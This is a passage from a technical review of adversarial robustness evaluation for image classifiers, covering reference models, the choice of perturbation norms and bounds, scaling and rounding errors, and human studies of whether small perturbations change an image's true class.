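| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 27.7 | 13.2 | 7.2 |
| Logit pairing, MNIST | 0.3 | 33.3 | 62.1 | 6.1 |
| Logit squeezing, MNIST | 0.3 | 37.3 | 65.7 | 2.6 |

SignHunter is far better than Bandits on both CIFAR-10 defences but far worse on both MNIST defences. Results on the natural network don't show this reversal, because all three attacks succeed there almost every time.

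Square Attack does worse than SignHunter on the challenge's secret network, although it looks like the strongest of the three attacks. In Croce and Hein's tests, with 5,000 queries per image, the network's accuracy was 53.10% under Square Attack and 47.16% under SignHunter. The difference of almost 600 test images is too large to be chance, but it may depend on settings. Square Attack's main setting controls the size of the squares. Its developers used 0.05 on natural ImageNet networks, 0.3 on the logit defences and 0.8 on robust MNIST networks. An attack tuned on one kind of reference model may therefore need different settings on another.

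### How a reference model ages

The 2018 network remains a common point of comparison, although its robust accuracy of 44.04% ranks 79th among the 99 entries on RobustBench, where the leader has 73.71%. A new defence with 60% robust accuracy would beat it by about 16 percentage points but still rank below more than thirty published models.

The old network has also become less useful for testing attacks. The best white-box attack in August 2018 reduced its accuracy to 44.71%, and AutoAttack later reduced it to 44.04%. The small difference suggests that 44.04% is close to the network's true robust accuracy. If so, even a much better attack could not lower it much further, and strong attacks would give similar results on this network, as they do on a naturally trained one. A newer model on which attacks still differ would be more informative.

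Replacing the old reference with the current leader creates another difficulty, because the two differ in almost everything, including architecture and training data. Entries that share more features show how much each change can matter:

- Gowal and colleagues trained three networks of increasing size with 100 million synthetic images each, which scored 58.50%, 63.38% and 66.10%.
- An earlier WideResNet-70-16 from the same group scored 57.14% without extra data and 65.87% with it.

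If a model trained with a new method scores three points higher than an older model, the whole gain may come from a larger network or more data. To test the method, researchers have to retrain the reference model with the same architecture, data and number of training steps as the new one.

A recent vision transformer illustrates both problems. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another, whereas convolutional networks slide small filters across the image. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 95.76% clean accuracy. It reports a 3.9-point improvement over a leaderboard entry with 71.07%, but the improvement over the current leader, whose results date from 2024, is 1.3 points. RobustBench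 does not list the transformer, so the RobustBench ranking alone does not identify the strongest published model.

The transformer's advantage also depends on its size, the length of training and the use of synthetic data. After 2,000 passes through the training data, the smaller transformer scored 71.31%, only 0.6 points above a WideResNet-70-16 trained with the same 50 million synthetic images. The 74.97% result came from a larger transformer and 10,000 passes. Synthetic data made an even bigger difference. In a shorter experiment with the smaller transformer, accuracy under 40-step PGD rose from 56.85% without synthetic images to 73.77% when they made up 90% of the training data.

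A reference model must also suit the bound under test. Seven RobustBench entries use a bound of 0.031 instead of the slightly larger 8/255. That difference matters little, but a different norm can matter a great deal. *Square Attack* tests the group's MNIST network, which was trained under an ℓ∞ bound, with an ℓ2 bound of 2.5. SignHunter left the network with 94.9% accuracy and Square Attack left it with 2.4%. A comparison on this network alone would mostly measure how well each attack handles the mismatch between norms.

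Testing on several models reduces the influence of any one of them. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues identify inconsistent choices of target model as a recurring flaw in research on attacks. AttackBench therefore ranks attacks by their average optimality across varied models.

An attack's average score still depends on which models are included. DeepFool, for example, beats AdvLib's Carlini–Wagner attack on the natural CIFAR-10 network but loses clearly on an adversarially trained one. If the average weights the two networks equally, Carlini–Wagner leads by 78.0% to 63.4%. If nine of ten models in the collection behaved like the natural one, DeepFool would lead by 66.3% to 64.4%. Publishing the scores for each model lets readers see such reversals.

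### Eighteen networks instead of two

Some researchers use reference models to find out why networks are vulnerable. Comparing a single natural network with a single robust one gives particularly weak evidence for this purpose, because almost any property will differ between the two and has an even chance of differing in the direction a theory predicts. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, instead compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, one naturally trained and 17 with varying degrees of robustness.

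Their theory concerns what they call a network's perceptual manifold for a class, the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% probability. To sample it, they start from an image of random noise and adjust the colour values by gradient steps until the probability passes 90%. They then measure in how many directions the samples vary. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the samples' principal directions, the participation ratio is

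PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. Two directions with variances of 10 and 1 give a ratio of 121/101, or about 1.2, because almost all the variation is along the first.

For photographs of a single CIFAR-10 class, the ratio is about 10. For the natural network's manifolds, it is about 3,060, close to the maximum of 3,072. Most samples look like noise to a person, though the network confidently classifies them as a cat or a truck. Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a set fills so much of image space that every photograph lies close to it, so a small perturbation is enough to reach it.

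They make the argument precise for a simplified case in which the manifold is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D = 3,072. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. In each of these, the image and the ellipsoid's centre are two random numbers between 0 and 1, whose squared difference averages 1/6. With d = 20 the term is 509, and it shrinks to zero as d approaches 3,072. The second term is the remaining distance within the ellipsoid's own directions. In their example, the total falls from about 500 to about 50.

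As the theory predicts, the more robust of the 18 networks had manifolds of lower dimension that lay farther from random images. The participation ratio fell to about 250 for the most robust networks, still about 25 times that of photographs. A few samples from these networks resembled the intended class. Samples from the leaderboard's fourth entry included recognisable horses, dogs and deer, from manifolds with participation ratios between 80 and 140.

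### What the correlation says about cause

Eighteen networks are a much harder test than two. If they were independent, a correlation stronger than about 0.47 in either direction would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. They are not fully independent, since many are wide residual networks and several were trained on synthetic images, so the effective number is smaller. Their robust accuracy is also unevenly spread. Judging by their leaderboard scores, the natural network has 0% and the other 17 have at least 41%.

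One exception to the trend shows that a network can gain considerable robustness while some of its manifolds remain almost as high-dimensional as the natural network's. This network has 43.21% robust accuracy, and its participation ratios range from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. Much higher robustness may still require low dimension, but the experiment cannot establish this, because a future network could combine high robustness with high dimension.

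The correlation also does not show whether low dimension causes robustness. It might, as the ellipsoid argument suggests, or adversarial training might produce both. Larger networks and more training data could also contribute to both. None of the 18 networks was trained to lower the dimension, which makes the trend more striking but also means that the comparison does not isolate the effect of dimension on robustness.

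The sampling method may also create part of the correlation. The starting noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, and sampling stops once the network is 90% confident. A fragile network reaches that level after a tiny change, so its samples are still nearly pure noise and have a very high participation ratio. A robust network requires larger, more structured changes, which lower the ratio. The measured dimension therefore partly measures how easily the network changes its answer, which is the property it is supposed to explain.

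The 90% threshold further complicates the comparison because it is much harder for a robust network to meet. Robust networks typically assign 60–70% probability to the right class on test images they classify correctly, while natural ones often assign 95% or more. Dividing all of a network's output scores by a constant greater than 1 would lower its confidence without changing its predictions or robust accuracy, but fewer images would pass the threshold, and the measured dimension could change.

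More closely matched networks would rule out some of these explanations. The three networks that Gowal and colleagues trained with 100 million synthetic images differ mainly in size, so a trend among them could not come from the amount of data. A direct test would be to train two networks that differ only in whether training penalizes high-dimensional manifolds, and compare their robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

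## The norm and size of the perturbation

A robust accuracy figure applies only to the norm and bound of the attack that produced it. For CIFAR-10, RobustBench uses bounds of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. These numbers can't be compared directly to tell which limit is looser, because the two norms measure a change in different ways.

### Four measures of a change

Write δ for the difference between the altered image and the original. It has one entry δᵢ for each of the 3,072 colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms belong to a set of four common measures of its size:

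- ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest change to any value
- ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²), the straight-line distance between the two images
- ‖δ‖₁ = Σ |δᵢ|, the total of all changes
- ‖δ‖₀ = the number of values that change at all

L0, the number of changed values, is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change does not change the count. Some authors count changed pixels instead, so a pixel with three changed colour values counts once.

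An ℓ∞ bound lets the attacker change every value slightly, but none by a large amount. An ℓ0 bound lets the attacker change a few values by any amount. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 bounds, the attacker can either spread the change over many values or concentrate it in a few, but ℓ2 restricts concentrated changes more. One change of 0.4 uses up as much of an ℓ1 bound as four changes of 0.1, and as much of an ℓ2 bound as sixteen changes of 0.1.

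The table shows both extremes for typical bounds. A level is one step on the 0–255 scale.

| Bound | Equal change to all 3,072 values | Most concentrated change |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8 levels each | 8 levels in one value |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 2.3 levels each | 127.5 levels in one value |
| ℓ1, 12 | 1.0 level each | 255 levels in each of 12 values |
| ℓ0, 12 values | not allowed | 255 levels in each of 12 values |

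### Why the two bounds do not convert

A change of 8/255 in every value has an ℓ2 length of √3,072 × 8/255 = 1.74, about three and a half times the ℓ2 bound of 0.5. A change of 0.5 in a single value satisfies the ℓ2 bound but is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. Neither region contains the other, but they overlap, and an attacker can stay within both by changing 254 values by 8/255 each.

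Which bound is harder to withstand depends on the model. Linear classifiers show this exactly. Suppose that a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of w·x + b, where w holds one weight per colour value. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, derive the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary between the classes:

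smallest ℓ∞ distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁ and smallest ℓ2 distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂.

An ℓ∞ attacker can therefore shift the score by up to 8/255 × ‖w‖₁, and an ℓ2 attacker by up to 0.5 × ‖w‖₂. If the classifier gives equal weight to k values and ignores the rest, ‖w‖₁ is √k times ‖w‖₂. The two attackers are equally strong when √k = 0.5/(8/255) = 15.9, or k = 254. The ℓ∞ attacker is 3.5 times as strong against a classifier that uses all 3,072 values, while the ℓ2 attacker is 16 times as strong against one that uses a single value.

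Neural networks, though nonlinear, also differ in how many input values their outputs depend on, so no fixed factor converts one bound into the other. A robust accuracy of 70% at ℓ2 0.5 therefore can't be ranked against 60% at ℓ∞ 8/255. Carlini and colleagues likewise consider it meaningless to compare an ℓ∞-robust defence with an ℓ0-robust one.

### Where 8/255 and 0.5 came from

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with a bound of 8 on the 0–255 scale, and their public challenge enforced the same limit. Later authors probably kept it to compare their results with earlier ones, and RobustBench made it a fixed rule. Risse and colleagues list 2/255 and 4/255 alongside 8/255 as the usual ℓ∞ bounds for CIFAR-10 and trace the denominator to 8-bit colour. They knew of no published reason for the standard bounds on any dataset.

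The origin of the ℓ2 bound of 0.5 is harder to trace. The bound was still unsettled in 2020, when *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues) used 1.0. *Generalist++* (2025) uses 128/255, or 0.502, which is about half the 8-bit range. The convention may have begun as a similar round number.

Although no reason is stated for the two customary bounds, they are similar fractions of the distances between classes. In a sample of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, Risse and colleagues found that the closest images from different classes were 0.27 apart in the ℓ∞ norm and 3.61 apart in the ℓ2 norm. The bounds are 12% and 14% of these distances. This similarity is probably a coincidence, and it does not show whether people still see the original class after perturbations of this size.

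### Robust accuracy as a curve

A model's robustness curve ρ(ε) gives its robust accuracy at every bound ε. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed replacing single-bound figures with these curves. Risse and colleagues checked 22 papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 still gave results for only one bound.

The robust accuracy curve starts at the clean accuracy and can never rise as ε grows. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it cannot exceed 10% at ε = 0.5. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker with this bound can turn any image into the same solid grey. A classifier assigns that grey image a single label, which is correct for only one class in ten. If a measured curve rises, or is still above 10% at ε = 0.5, the attack is faulty.

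The curve contains the same information as the full list of smallest adversarial distances d(x). The median distance is the bound at which the curve passes 50%. The mean distance is the area under the curve:

mean of d(x) = ∫ ρ(ε) dε, with ε running from 0 upwards,

because each image adds to the curve's height until ε reaches its own distance. The mean and the median therefore also reduce the curve to one number, and each can hide a difference that the other reveals.

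An attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation produces the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε in one run per image. PGD works with a fixed bound, so the simplest method is to repeat it for each ε. A binary search for each image is faster. If the attack succeeds at 16/255, the next attempt uses 8/255, and if that fails, the third uses 12/255. Five attempts narrow a range of 32 levels to one.

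### Models whose curves cross

If one model's curve lies above another's everywhere, the choice of bound does not affect their order, but curves can cross. Suppose that the smallest adversarial perturbation is 6/255 for every image on model A, while on model B it is 3/255 for half the images and 12/255 for the other half. At a bound of 5/255, robust accuracy is 100% for A and 50% for B. At 8/255, it is 0% for A and 50% for B. For any two finite lists of bounds with no bound in common, Risse and colleagues construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every bound on the first list and the other is more robust at every bound on the second.

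They also found reversals among real CIFAR-10 models. The table converts their error rates to robust accuracy under PGD in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss, designed for proofs | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

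Adversarial training produced the best of the four robust models at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. This doesn't show that adversarial training is a poor defence at 8/255, because all five networks were very small, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and at least one of the robust models was trained for a bound of only 2/255. The much larger network that Mądry and colleagues trained for 8/255 keeps 44.04% accuracy at that bound. The reversal between 1/255 and 4/255 is more instructive, because papers on CIFAR-10 have used bounds throughout this range.

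Dong and colleagues compared that larger network with TRADES. Against white-box attacks, TRADES was more accurate at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. The second bound is almost five times the customary one, so this reversal does not cast doubt on the usual ranking.

In Dong and colleagues' results, the curves for two other defenses, random self-ensemble and the convex outer polytope method, cross at smaller bounds. The first adds noise inside the network and averages several answers, and the second trains a network so that its robustness is easier to prove. They attacked both with BIM, which is essentially PGD without a random start.

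| Model | Clean accuracy | Median ℓ∞ distance | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random self-ensemble | 86.1% | 0.018 | 23.5% |
| Convex outer polytope | 66.3% | 0.016 | 34.3% |

The first model has the larger median distance, but the second is 10.8 points more accurate at 8/255. Their accuracy curves must therefore cross between 0.016 and 0.031. The second model's accuracy starts much lower but declines more slowly. Part of the first model's lead at small bounds may come from its randomness, which makes attacks less reliable, so a stronger attack might move the crossing or remove it.

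Recent models also change rank. *Adversarial Frontiers* reports that 17 CIFAR-10 defences move by at least five ranks under the ℓ2 norm when the bound differs from RobustBench's value. Rank changes can exaggerate the differences between models, since neighbouring models may be only a fraction of a point apart. Some of the changes may also be due to chance, since the test set has 1,000 images.

The same paper proposes a way to rank models without choosing an arbitrary bound. It compares each model's accuracy at each ε with the highest accuracy that any model in the collection reaches there, and scores the model by how far it falls short over the whole range. The score still depends on the collection of models and the range of ε. Someone who cares only about small perturbations could prefer a model with a worse overall score, so the full curve of accuracy against ε remains more useful than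 any summary of it.

### A model trained for one norm and attacked in another

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tested how well robustness carries over between norms. They used the wide network architecture of Mądry and colleagues, an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255 and an ℓ1 bound of 2000/255, or about 7.8, which is enough to change almost eight color values from their minimum to their maximum. They trained two of their networks against both kinds of attack, one on both adversarial versions of each image and the other on only the more damaging version. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images. The last column gives the union accuracy, which counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under both kinds of attack.

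| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both versions | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| More damaging version | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

The ℓ∞-trained network loses more than 50 points when the attacker switches to the ℓ1 norm. Training against ℓ1 attacks seems to carry over much better, but the sizes of the bounds may explain part of this. At the customary ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, the ℓ1-trained network would probably score considerably lower than 53.4%.

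If one network could match those trained against a single attack, its union accuracy (the share of images it classifies correctly under both attacks) could reach 66.2%. The best network trained against both attacks reached 61.1%, about five points lower. The images it misclassifies under one attack are almost all the same as those it misclassifies under the other. If the failures were unrelated, only 65.7% × 62.5% = 41.1% of images would survive both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the perturbation.

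Tramèr and Boneh also prove that robustness to one norm can conflict completely with robustness to another. In the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse the many weak features with a tiny change to each, and an ℓ1 attacker with a bound of 2 can reverse the single strong feature. A positive example after the first attack and a negative example after the second both usually have a positive strong feature and negative weak ones, and they follow the same distribution. A classifier therefore labels the same share of each kind as positive, which is right for the first and wrong for the second. Its accuracies under the two attacks always add up to 100%, so their average is no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10 the measured conflict is far milder, and Tramèr and Boneh do not take their theorem as evidence that it is unavoidable on real images.

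ℓ1 results depend heavily on the attack. An ℓ1 version of PGD that follows the steepest direction changes only one colour value per step, which makes it very slow. Tramèr and Boneh therefore designed an attack called SLIDE, which changes many of the values with the largest gradients at once. On the ℓ∞-trained network, SLIDE left an accuracy of 19.4% and an older optimisation attack, EAD, left 17.6%. The gradient-free Pointwise Attack left 52.7%. A researcher who had tried only the last would have concluded that ℓ∞ training protects fairly well against ℓ1 attacks.

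Robustness seems to carry over better from ℓ∞ to ℓ2. Dong and colleagues found that adversarially trained models remained the most robust of those they tested under ℓ2 attacks, although most of the alternatives were weak defences. Risse and colleagues found that a small network trained for ℓ∞ attacks was more robust under both norms than a version trained for ℓ2 attacks. This is probably because the ℓ2 version was trained for a bound of 0.1, while the ℓ∞ bound of 2/255 permits perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.43.

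A network that withstands perturbations in two norms separately may still fail when an attacker combines them. Tramèr and Boneh combined a reduced ℓ∞ perturbation with a reduced ℓ1 perturbation, and accuracy fell from 61.1% to 58.0%. Combining ℓ∞ changes with small rotations and shifts had a larger effect, lowering another network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. Rotations and shifts lie outside all the usual norm bounds, because moving an image by one pixel can change thousands of values considerably.

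An ℓ1 attack that breaks an ℓ∞ defence exposes a practical limitation, but Carlini and colleagues do not consider the defence refuted if its designers claimed only ℓ∞ robustness.

### Recent results for several norms

Newer papers often report union accuracy over the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, but the figures are hard to compare. *S2O* (2026) tests a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at two sets of bounds:

| Set | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
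|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller bounds | 2/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Larger bounds | 8/255 | 1.5 | 12 |

With the smaller bounds, the ℓ∞ test is redundant. A change of 2/255 in every value has an ℓ2 length of only 0.43, so a model that withstands every ℓ2 perturbation up to 0.5 also withstands every permitted ℓ∞ perturbation. With the larger bounds, ℓ∞ perturbations can reach an ℓ2 length of 1.74, which exceeds the ℓ2 bound. Union accuracy therefore effectively measures robustness to two norms with the smaller bounds and three with the larger ones.

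The word "union" is not always used in the same sense either. *Generalist++* reports that a ResNet-18 has 46.24% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 65.09% under ℓ2 attacks, and its "Union" column gives 55.67%, the average of the two. The true union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under both attacks, cannot exceed 46.24% and could be as low as 11.33% if the two attacks broke entirely different images.

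Genuine union accuracies remain low on harder datasets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which combines several specialised networks, reports 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.86% and 15.21% for two earlier methods.

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench under several norms and reports a gap of 23.5 points, but the experiment is too unclear to support a conclusion. Talluri first describes the gap as the difference between average and worst-case robustness, but later describes it as the drop from ℓ∞ accuracy to worst-case accuracy and gives the average-to-worst difference as 11.2 points. The paper lists four or five bounds for each norm without stating which produced the gap, although a larger ℓ1 bound alone could widen it. For three of the ten models, it lists scores that belong to other networks on RobustBench. For example, it gives a WideResNet-28-10 a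 score of 64.58%, which is the score of a WideResNet-106-16. The smaller network's score is 60.73%.

### Errors of scale

A bound also needs a unit. The bound 8/255 is for colour values between 0 and 1, but many programs rescale images before passing them to the network. If the attack works on the rescaled values and the bound stays at 8/255, the attacker's limit differs from the one in the paper.

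One common rescaling method subtracts each colour channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which is near 0.25 for CIFAR-10. This makes every change about four times as large, so a change of 8/255 after rescaling is only about 2/255 in the original image. Another method stretches the pixel range to run from −1 to 1, which doubles every change.

| Scale of the network's input | Correct bound | Actual limit if the bound stays at 8/255 |
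|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.031 | 8 levels |
| −1 to 1 | 0.063 | 4 levels |
| Divided by a deviation of 0.25 | 0.125 | 2 levels |
| 0 to 255 | 8 | 0.03 levels |

Such an error can change measured accuracy more than most improvements in training do. In tests by Dong and colleagues, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy and 48.3% accuracy under BIM at 8/255, an average loss of 4.9 points for each of the 8 levels. If each level lowers accuracy by roughly the same amount, a bound that permits only 2 levels would give an accuracy of about 78%, almost 30 points too high.

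The bound of 0.031 that TRADES and a few other RobustBench entries use is a much smaller discrepancy. It equals 7.9/255, and at 4.9 points per level, the difference from 8/255 amounts to about half a point. That is still more than the 0.34 points between TRADES and the network of Rice and colleagues, which was tested at 8/255.

ℓ2 distances have a further source of confusion, because some authors divide them by the square root of the number of values. Dong and colleagues do this for ImageNet, where image sizes vary between models. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ℓ2 bound of 0.5 would become 0.009 in this form. A reader who mistook a divided bound of 0.031 for an ordinary one would think the attacker very weak, although it permits a change of about 8 levels in every value.

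### Clipping and rounding

Every value in the altered image must also stay between 0 and 1, so attacks clip the image, replacing values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. With a bound of 8/255, a stored value of 3 can therefore become anything from 0 to 11. Clipping has to use the same scale as the image. If the image has been normalized by subtracting the mean and dividing by 0.25, valid values run from about −2 to 2. Clipping these to between 0 and 1 would destroy much of the picture and make the attack seem far stronger than its bound allows.

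Clipping never breaks a norm bound, because it only moves values back towards the original. It can weaken an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack, though, because if the attack increases a value already at its maximum, clipping cancels the change and part of the bound goes unused. SLIDE avoids this by ignoring values that cannot move further in the desired direction.

Most attacks calculate with fractions of a level, but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers. Rounding matters little at a bound of exactly 8/255, because a change of 8 levels stays the same and a smaller one cannot round to more than 8. At 0.031, the largest allowed change is 7.9 levels, which rounds to 8 and slightly exceeds the bound. An attacker who has to save the image and obey the bound is therefore limited to changes of 7 levels, which may raise robust accuracy by several points.

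Under the other norms, rounding can shrink or enlarge a perturbation. An ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by 2.3 levels, which rounds to 2 and reduces the norm to 0.43. An ℓ1 perturbation of 2000/255, spread evenly, changes each value by 0.65 levels, which rounds to 1 and increases the norm from 7.8 to 12.0, far beyond the bound.

Very small distances may not exist in stored images. The smallest change to an 8-bit image is one level, or 0.0039. Dong and colleagues report a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.002 under BIM for a naturally trained ResNet-56, which is about half a level. The network is fragile, since its accuracy at 8/255 is 0.0%, but two attacks with median distances of 0.001 and 0.002 may do equally well on saved files. To find out, a researcher has to save the altered images, reload them, and check both the size of the change and the network's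 prediction.

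## Whether the bound preserves the image's true class

Robust accuracy rests on the assumption that no change within the bound alters an image's true class, so any answer other than the original class is an error. But if an attack has made a picture of a horse look like a dog, a network that answers "dog" is arguably right, and that answer still counts as an error.

The true class here means the class that people see. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) defines ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change to an image x that makes people see another class. For a perturbation bound ε, a classifier that always agreed with people would fail the benchmark on every image with ε*(x) ≤ ε, so its robust accuracy could not exceed the share of images with ε*(x) > ε. If no change within the bound of 8/255 alters the class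 people see, this maximum is 100%.

Few authors have checked whether the perturbation bound preserves the image's true class. According to *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), 27 of 32 surveyed papers used pixel norms in their attacks. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, and the rest gave no justification. In the paper's experiment with human subjects, no pixel norm fitted human perception.

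### A predicted limit near 90%

The most direct test on CIFAR-10 comes from the group that trained RobustBench's leading network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, first asked how far larger networks and more data could raise robust accuracy. They trained networks of eight sizes on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and fitted formulas to the results. For synthetic images as good as real ones, one of these formulas is

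L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

where L is the loss on test images, including attacked ones, N the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but the last never does. A straight line fitted to the trained networks converts loss to accuracy under a PGD attack:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L.

A network with 316 million parameters and 100 million perfect training images would have a loss of 0.06 + 0.14 + 0.48 = 0.68, or an accuracy of about 74%. Making both ten times larger would raise accuracy to 81%. As both grow without limit, the loss approaches 0.48 and accuracy approaches 89.8%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the top processors of 2024.

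This limit is a rough extrapolation. The formula assumes a constant term, which a simpler fit in the same paper doesn't have. For one synthetic dataset, the simpler fit predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, which is below the minimum of 0.56 given by the formula with a constant. The linear conversion from loss to accuracy is also doubtful far below the observed losses, since it would give 126% accuracy at a loss of zero. Even if the limit is real, it could come from the training method rather than the images.

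### Three people and 2,629 images

To find out whether the images themselves explained the errors, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team chose one of the ten classes for each attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, did the same. The three people also labelled the original photographs.

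An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. Of the attacked images, 1,902 were valid and 727 were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, or about 284, most raters gave the same wrong label as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive, because the attack had added features of another class, such as a bird, a deer or a dog. In the other invalid images, raters could not make out a clear object.

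The average person labelled about 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked images correctly, or 64%. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would label the other 7,371 correctly, which gives an estimated human score of 90.46%. They then removed the 727 invalid images from the benchmark and recalculated both scores.

| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
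| People (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

The network's accuracy rises to 79.49% because its 7,371 correct answers are divided by 9,273 images instead of 10,000. It could not have fallen, because the filter removes only images that the network got wrong. The human estimate rises by about as much, so the network is no closer to it than before. Other researchers cannot reuse the list of invalid images for a different network, because AutoAttack would alter the photographs differently.

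The human estimate is close to the 89.8% from the scaling formula, and Bartoldson and colleagues consider the two results consistent. Both figures could easily be off by several points, so the close match is weak evidence that they have the same cause.

### How much of the human error came from the attack

People were about 25 points more accurate on the original photographs than on the attacked versions, which puts their accuracy on the originals near 89%. They therefore misread roughly 300 of the 2,629 photographs before any attack. The human estimate falls 9.5 points short of 100%. About 3 of those points come from photographs that were already difficult and 6.5 from the attack, but Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the whole shortfall to invalid attacked images.

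The validity rule has the same weakness, because it ignores how people labelled the original. The network has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, so it misclassified 632 of the 2,629 photographs without an attack. AutoAttack's standard code leaves such images unaltered. If the team used it in the usual way, about a quarter of the "attacked" images were ordinary photographs, and some of the 727 invalid ones may be among them. The attack would then have lowered human accuracy on the remaining 1,997 by about 33 points instead of 25.

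The rule is lenient in other respects. If an attacked image could equally well be a cat or a dog and all four raters guess between the two, at least two will be right in 11 of 16 cases, so the image would usually count as valid. This would happen even more often if some raters guessed with high confidence. The count of 727 may therefore include photographs that were unclear from the start and leave out many that the attack made ambiguous.

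The 90.46% also doesn't measure human robust accuracy in the sense used for networks, because AutoAttack searched for changes that fool the network. An attack designed to fool people might fool them more often. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their estimates as upper bounds. If people would misread 2% of the 7,371 images they were not shown, the estimate would drop to 89.0%.

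The raters were a few members of the team, and the web page told them that the images were perturbed. It apparently showed each original directly after its attacked version, so the first answer could influence the second. Giving the two versions to separate groups of outside raters would have avoided this. The team has put some of the images in a public online quiz, but no other group appears to have repeated the full rating.

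The 284 deceptive images, 2.8% of the test set, are the best evidence that a change of 8/255 can alter the class that people see. Such a change in class does not explain most of the network's failures, since 1,902 of the 2,629 (72%) were on images that passed the validity rule.

### Other experiments with people

Experiments with larger images support the idea that attacks on robust networks also affect people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed online participants altered ImageNet photographs of animals for 0.2 seconds. Perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 30 computed on an adversarially trained network changed about 90% of people's answers, while those computed on an ordinary network had hardly any effect. Longer viewing times of up to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

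This explains why the problem emerged only once networks became fairly robust. A natural network responds to patterns that people do not notice, so an attack on it can leave the picture looking the same. A robust network is insensitive to most of these patterns, so an attack has to alter shapes and textures that people also use. However, the size of the effect does not carry over to CIFAR-10. An ℓ2 change of 30 spread evenly over an ImageNet picture is about 20 levels per colour value, well above the 8 levels allowed on CIFAR-10. It also took a perturbation about twice as large to disrupt people as much as the robust networks.

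*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes an attack on a CIFAR-100 defence within the customary bound of 8/255. Fort showed two of the successful results to a lecture audience, with a short list of possible classes. Most of the audience agreed with the model's labels, which were road for a house and mountain for a sea. Two selected images show that this can happen, but they do not establish how often it does.

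Salvatore and colleagues, whose 18 networks include the one from the human study, still held the older view in March 2026, writing that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. This fairly describes attacks on natural networks, but the deceptive images show that it is not true in general.

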